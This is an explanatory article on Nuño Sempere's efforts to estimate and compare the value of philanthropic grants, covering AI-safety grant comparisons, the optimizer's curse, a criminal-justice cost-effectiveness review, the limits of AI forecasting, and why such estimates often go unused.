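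If both ranges were accurate 90% intervals with independent errors, they would fail to overlap about 2% of the time when equally wide, and never more than 10% of the time. That is between one and five of the 45 pairs. The ranges must have been much too narrow, unless the two methods led people to answer different questions. Sempere also thought they were too narrow, and partly blamed his instructions, which did not make clear whether he wanted a grant's actual or expected value. One participant had a single mismatch and another had six.

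Each participant then looked at both sets of results and made best guesses, which Sempere scaled to total 100 points per participant. One participant gave GovAI 71 points and the scholarships 21.2, a ratio of 3.3. These points measure total value, not value per dollar. Open Philanthropy puts the cost of the scholarships at about $159,000, so GovAI's value per dollar is only about 1.2 times that of the scholarships.

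About a month after the first estimates, the participants discussed the grants for an hour and again divided roughly 100 points among the grants. This time they largely agreed. The narrowest of the six ranges for GovAI ran from 48 to 90, the widest from 0.1 to 1,000, and another from −16 to 54. All six included the values from 48 to 54. Many participants gave most of the value to a single grant and considered several others close to worthless. The participants still disagreed about how much harm grants could have done.

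### Agreement and accuracy

Overlap is an easy test to pass, since a range from 0.1 to 1,000 overlaps with almost anything. A commenter noticed that in the published results, one participant's range for the AI Fellowship ran from 250 to 320, although the same person's median was 35. The figures from before the discussion are means and those from after it are medians, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the discussion.

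Sempere considered the agreement a weak sign of accuracy. He cited Aumann's agreement theorem, according to which rational people who start from the same beliefs and know each other's current probabilities cannot keep disagreeing. However, the theorem doesn't imply that people who agree have reasoned well, and Sempere acknowledged that social pressure could also have produced the agreement.

Agreement between estimates can be misleading. Suppose that six estimates each have an error with variance σ², and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The observed variance among the six is on average σ²(1 − ρ), while the expected squared error of their mean is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/6). With independent errors, these are σ² and 0.17σ². If a discussion raises ρ to 0.8 without teaching anyone anything, the estimates move closer together and their variance falls to 0.2σ², but the expected squared error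 of their mean rises to 0.83σ². If people instead share knowledge, σ² falls and the mean may improve. An observer who sees only the final estimates can't tell which has happened.

Several details of the experiment suggest that the participants' errors were correlated. Sempere recruited friends and colleagues and gave them a briefing that included his own opinions of the grants. He was not very worried about anchoring them, since forecasters also anchor on base rates (how often similar events have happened). A commenter replied that Sempere would naturally trust an anchor made of his own opinions. However, one participant skipped the discussion and read only the notes, but still agreed with the rest about GovAI. This is evidence against pressure during the discussion, but not against the influence of the notes. Sempere suggested asking a separate group to make independent estimates, which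 would be a much better test.

Some participants were harsher than he was. One called the results "clearly mediocre", thought some of the others' ranges were unreasonably narrow and wanted far more data, such as a table of everything a programme's grantees had produced. Another was very surprised by the totals the app produced and came away sceptical of pairwise comparisons. This participant attributed the later agreement to common sense and to people moving points between grants, which would mean that the comparisons added little to the final answer.

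The experiment took 20 to 40 hours of work, or 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. At that rate, evaluating the 300 to 1,000 grants that Sempere guessed EA funders made each year would take the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time workers. He recommended the method for quick first evaluations and for finding disagreements. For important decisions, he preferred to model each step from a project to its effect, as he did for GovAI, because others can then challenge the steps.

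He still liked expressing results as relative values, because the ratio between two projects may stay the same when the unit changes, say from years of healthy life to fractions of humanity's future. This works best for similar projects. If the future turns out to be larger than people thought, the ratio between two AI-safety grants may hold, but the ratio between a malaria charity and an AI-safety grant will change.

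### Asking language models many times

QURI later proposed a related procedure for language models, called "opinion fuzzing". The user puts the same question to several models, in different wordings and from different simulated points of view, and studies both the average and the spread of the answers. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested models on interpreting legal language and found that changing a question's format could lead a model to a wildly different conclusion. The researchers who valued the nine grants had a similar problem when they switched from pairs to a tree.

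Repetition is much cheaper with models. At the prices in the proposal, 400 short queries cost between 11 cents and $3.80, depending on the model. Entrants in Metaculus's forecasting contests for AI already combined repeated answers in a simple way. The top performer in the last quarter of 2024 collected eight answers from two models, dropped the two most extreme and averaged the other six. An analysis of a later contest found that combining answers was among the practices that helped most.

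The questions in those contests resolved, which made it possible to show that averaging helped, but value estimates rarely resolve. The proposal also includes the caveat that models share training data, so their answers may cluster tightly around the wrong value. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging a thousand answers only reduces the expected squared error to about half that of a single answer.

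## Objections to quantifying so much, and the replies

### The optimizer's curse

A funder who has estimates for many projects will usually back the one with the highest estimate. The evaluator is likely to have overrated that project, so on average it will do less good than estimated. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. They were describing a general problem with ranking options by noisy estimates, not responding to Sempere.

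*Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the EA Forum, gives their simplest example. Three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a funder who picks that option will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average. With ten worthless options the figure is 1.54, and with a hundred it is 2.51. Estimating more projects therefore makes the highest estimate less reliable, though it also gives the funder more chances to find a good project. The effect weakens when the true values are far apart, because the best option then usually gets the highest estimate. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some of the original figures, which came from a faulty simulation, but the corrected figures show the same pattern.

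The remedy is to pull every estimate towards what is typical, and to pull harder on the less reliable ones. Suppose that the true values of projects follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ² (the prior), and that an estimate x has a normal error with variance σ². The best guess at the true value is then

(τ²x + σ²m)/(τ² + σ²).

With m = 1, τ = 1, x = 10 and σ = 3, this gives 1.9. A more careful estimate of 4, with σ = 0.5, falls only to 3.4 and now ranks above the first. If all the estimates have the same σ and prior, the correction lowers the funder's expectations but doesn't change the ranking.

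Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, used this reasoning to make a broader objection in *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)* (2011). He argued that an estimate based on many guesses must be combined with a prior before anyone acts on it. He was answering critics who wanted GiveWell to follow the highest expected value, however rough the estimate. Combining estimates with a prior greatly reduces extraordinary ones. With the prior above, an estimate of 1,000 with a σ of 1,000 shrinks to 1.001. According to *My notes on why we can’t take expected value estimates*, Karnofsky also thought that this adjustment is usually too hard to formalise. He thought donors should not rely entirely on explicit formulas.

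But the correction is itself a calculation, and a donor who makes it by intuition still needs a prior. Evaluators can sometimes get one from the estimates themselves, using the hierarchical Bayesian analysis that Smith and Winkler used. The variance among many estimates is, on average, the prior's variance (τ²) plus the error variance (σ²). If the variance among the estimates is 10 and σ² is 9, then τ² is about 1.

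This correction works only if the evaluator knows σ. Someone who wrongly believed σ was 1.5 would infer a τ² of 7.75 and correct the estimate of 10 to 8.0 instead of 1.9. The researchers who valued Open Philanthropy's AI-safety grants gave ranges that were much too narrow, so they would have made this mistake.

### Ranges too wide to guide a choice

One reader of Sempere's five-step programme expected an honest estimate for a longtermist project to span at least seven orders of magnitude, some of it negative, and thought most people would then just compare the means. In the 2023 debate *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, another commenter argued that such figures would mislead donors who did not know the field well. Stuart Buck added that a funder could justify any grant by adjusting the probabilities.

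Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at a longtermist fund, defended rough estimates with two examples that he called terrible. He gave a campaign to regulate the training of advanced AI a 4% chance of success, and guessed that success would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. The expected reduction is 0.04 × 0.01, or 400 millionths. He then valued a year's work by an average participant in a training programme for AI-safety researchers. He assumed that 3,000 researcher-years had solved 1% of the problem of aligning AI with human values, and that solving it was half of what humanity needed. That gives 0.5 × 0.01/3,000, or about 1.7 millionths. By these estimates, the campaign is 240 times as valuable as the year's work, and it would still be more valuable if the first figure were ten times too high and the second ten times too low.

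Getting the sign of an estimate wrong is a bigger worry than getting its size wrong. Larsen noted that a badly designed regulator might do five points of harm instead of one point of good. If the chance of that is one in six, the expected benefit is zero. An evaluator who works this out at least knows to study how often such laws go wrong next.

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics early, denied that longtermist projects lack feedback. His team can test how well it finds known viruses in sequencing data. But to estimate how much this work reduces extinction risk, an evaluator must also guess how likely the next catastrophic pandemic is to come from a known virus and how much early detection would help. Evaluators won't be able to check those guesses against events, as they can with Sentinel's forecasts.

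Sempere replies that even very wide estimates can rule out dead ends. His main example comes from a field with more evidence than AI safety.

### The criminal-justice review

Between 2013 and 2021 Open Philanthropy gave about $200 million to criminal-justice reform in the United States. In *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, Sempere (2022) estimated the benefit of such spending in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year in full health. He assumed that $2 billion to $20 billion would buy a 1% to 10% chance of cutting the prison population by 25% to 75%, 5 to 50 years sooner than would otherwise happen. He valued a year out of prison at 0.2 to 6 QALYs. The top figure would mean that prison is five times as bad as ordinary life is good.

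He compared this with the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people. He also modelled one of the most promising reforms, closing the Rikers Island jail in New York.

| Project | 90% interval, $ per QALY | Original mean | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic reform | 1,300 to 290,000 | 76,000 | 8,160 |
| Closing Rikers | 200 to 19,000 | 5,000 | 837 |
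| GiveDirectly | 160 to 2,700 | 900 | 690 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 90 to 800 | about 330 | 245 |

Sempere originally averaged the cost per QALY, which commenters pointed out was the wrong quantity. Suppose $100 million is equally likely to buy 100,000 QALYs or 1,000. The cost per QALY is then either $1,000 or $100,000, which averages to $50,500. But the funder can expect 50,500 QALYs on average, at about $1,980 each. Sempere added a correction that divided the mean cost by the mean number of QALYs.

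This cut the figure for systemic reform by a factor of nine and almost closed the gap between Rikers and cash transfers. Bed nets still came out ahead of systemic reform. The ranges for the two do not overlap, and Sempere's inputs imply a chance of less than 1% that systemic reform was more cost-effective.

Other people's inputs gave different answers. One commenter under *A Critical Review*, who had received money from Open Philanthropy, guessed that the funder had originally expected $500 million to $5 billion to buy a 5% to 50% chance of success. Those inputs make reform 20 times as cost-effective, at about $410 per QALY, which beats cash transfers. Another commenter thought Sempere's costs were four or five orders of magnitude above those of policy campaigns by EA charities. Sempere replied that those charities choose unusually easy campaigns, often in poorer countries, whereas many American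 voters dislike leniency towards criminals. He had also left out government savings on prisons and the crimes that released prisoners commit, and he considered these omissions among the model's weakest points.

A 90% interval covers only the uncertainty the evaluator put into the model, so ranges that do not overlap can still rank the projects wrongly. In this case, Open Philanthropy also had its own figures. Chloe Cockburn, who ran the programme, said in 2020 that they made reform about a quarter as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. Sempere's corrected means made it about a thirtieth as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation. The two estimates differ by a factor of about eight, but both rank reform lower, and this agreement supports his reply better than the gap between his own ranges does.

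### Forecasting AI

Widening a range does not help if the truth is something the forecaster never considered. Bayesian updating only moves probability among the hypotheses a person already has. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) suspects that this problem is common with AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had studied the dangers of AI for years but did not foresee the rise of large language models. Sempere (2024) listed other frameworks that had missed something crucial. For instance, Robin Hanson had described a future in which digital copies of particular people came first, and Eric Drexler had expected many specialised systems instead of general-purpose models.

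Quantification also faces practical obstacles. Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of human-level AI that forecasters might use. Questions about catastrophe resolve too late for anyone to learn from them. Rewards can distort the answers, since a forecaster has little reason to predict unimaginable wealth if that wealth would make the prize worthless. A warning may also lead people to prevent the event, which makes a good forecast look bad.

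Even without these distortions, an accurate forecaster can look worse than a complacent one for decades. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is a 36% chance that 50 years will pass without one. All that time, someone who always says 0% will have a slightly better Brier score than someone who says 2%.

Forecasters' record on AI is mixed. According to Open Philanthropy, Metaculus analysed 152 resolved AI questions and found that its forecasts were better than chance but worse than its average for all subjects. Progress in language models surprised most forecasters in 2022 and 2023. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes how they then overestimated progress in 2025. On long-range forecasting in general, Sempere cites early research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years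 out. He also cites a later Tetlock study in which experts forecast slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead and got a Brier score of 0.07, though such variables may be easy to predict because they change little.

Sempere does not conclude that people should stop using numbers. He thinks scenario planning, one alternative, might require even more assumptions about the shape of events and give planners no way to notice when every scenario is wrong.

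His doubts about high estimates of AI risk were likewise about particular numbers and the confidence people had in them. In 2023 he explained that he distrusted figures such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070 because they depended on long chains of reasoning with vague concepts. People who found the idea absurd also tended to ignore the subject, so the arguments against it had received less work. Yet he gave his own estimate of about 10%, and suggested that forecasters also estimate the chance that their model is roughly right. If a model gives 80%, has an even chance of being right, and the risk is 5% if it is wrong, the overall estimate is 42.5%.

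### When the measure becomes the goal

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a danger that would remain even if every estimate were accurate, which he calls value capture. People with rich and subtle values adopt a simplified version of them, usually a number, and base their decisions on that instead. Someone who buys a step counter to get healthier may end up caring mainly about steps. Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) contrasts such metrics with the points in a game, which players can forget when the game is over. This too is a general argument, but it is relevant to anyone who tries to measure everything.

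People can also game public targets. Votes, which Sempere used to value LessWrong, can mislead even when nobody games them. Sempere noted in 2020 that as a forum grows, a post that would once have got 50 upvotes may get 100, so the site's output could seem to double without any improvement in the posts. That does little harm in a single evaluation with no money attached. But if a funder paid LessWrong by the vote, its staff would have a reason to promote introductory posts and topics everybody has an opinion on.

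Forecasters have similar trouble with their own scores. Sempere points out that scoring rules that reward honest probabilities often discourage people from sharing information, since helping a rival can lower their own ranking. Teams reduce this problem because their members benefit from one another's knowledge. Metaculus also rewarded people for forecasting on many questions, which left them less time for each.

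Funding thresholds give people who run a programme an incentive to favour inputs that keep it above the threshold. Open Philanthropy valued a year out of prison at $50,000 and a year out of jail at $100,000, and wanted benefits worth at least 100 times the grant. Cockburn thought that a year out of jail could be worth $250,000, which would make every jail project look 2.5 times as good. She may have been right, but Sempere expected people who run a programme to be very optimistic about their own cause.

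Private estimates avoid most of this, since nobody gains by gaming a number that only its author uses. They protect less against value capture, as the step counter example shows. An evaluator may come to favour whatever is easiest to estimate. One participant in the forum debate feared that a longtermist evaluator would favour work on climate change over AI safety for that reason.

In Sempere's defence, he tries to estimate the good a project does rather than a proxy for it, and he is willing to overrule his estimates, as he did with one output of ALLFED's model. This defence is weaker for the narrow units his programme starts with, such as quality-adjusted research papers. A count of those papers is a proxy, and people can start treating it as a goal long before anyone converts it into a more general unit.

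### Estimates that nobody uses

Sempere made the most damaging criticism of his own programme in July 2023, when he wrote that his bet on ambitious value estimation had "flopped in comparison to what it could have been". He had explained why a few days earlier in *Measure is unceasing* (Sempere, 2023). The FTX Future Fund, which used some of QURI's tools, no longer existed, and Open Philanthropy had shown little interest in estimating everything. He thought his mistake was to do work whose value depended on other people's decisions, though he was unsure how much this mattered compared with, for example, the quality of the work.

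He had made the same mistake before. He had dropped out of university to design a randomised trial of ESPR, a rationality camp, but the decision to run the trial was not his. Some students were randomly assigned to groups, but nobody collected data on them before and after the camp. The camp later expanded anyway.

The criminal-justice review came too late to affect the decision it criticised. Open Philanthropy had already turned the programme into a separate organisation, Just Impact, in 2021, with $50 million in initial funding. Open Philanthropy's *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* presents this as a natural progression that might attract other donors. Open Philanthropy also had estimates of its own. In 2019 it published its reasons for thinking that GiveWell's top charities were increasingly hard to beat, and it committed about half of the $200 million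 after that. Sempere considered many explanations for this, including inertia, the politics of its donors and the awkwardness of dismissing staff.

Open Philanthropy replied in the comments on *A Critical Review* that it had chosen a slow exit so that future grantees and staff would trust it. The apparent jump in 2019 came from recording multi-year grants in full at the start, while the programme's budget stayed at about $25 million a year from 2017 to 2021. Sempere still wondered why the funder had made so many long commitments at that point. If its answer is right, a better estimate of cost per QALY would have changed little, because the funder already accepted the ranking and was spending money to protect its reputation, a benefit Sempere's model left out.

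Ozzie Gooen, who had given feedback on a draft, said his opinion of Open Philanthropy was about the same after reading the review. He also warned that criticising it in public is risky, because many potential evaluators hope for its funding. In the *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* debate, he added that a few funders supply most longtermist money, which leaves a public evaluator with few donors to advise. Larks, a forum user who reviewed AI-safety organisations for years, described the work as somewhat painful and never knew how many people it helped, though some donors did say, occasionally years later, that they had benefited.

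In October 2025 Sempere wrote that people in and around EA who build tools for forecasting and reasoning often neglect distribution, and will probably fail because too few people use their tools. Asked for examples, he named Squiggle and RoastMyPost. Gooen replied that this felt "highly targeted", and that he found it hard to combine technical progress, running a nonprofit and marketing when he was most of the team. Sempere answered that he liked the work and wished more people knew about it.

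An estimate can repay its cost by improving a decision only slightly, if someone acts on it. The study of nine AI-safety grants took at most 40 hours, or $4,000 at an assumed $100 an hour, and the grants totaled about $4.1 million. Spending that money 0.1% better would have covered the cost. If there were only a 1% chance that the funder would listen, the improvement would have to be about 10%.

After his disappointment, Sempere considered tying his research to specific decisions and charging a high price for it, so that clients would be less likely to waste it. His consulting firm fitted that plan. Gooen still saw much value in detailed estimates for individuals, who can act on the results without persuading a foundation.
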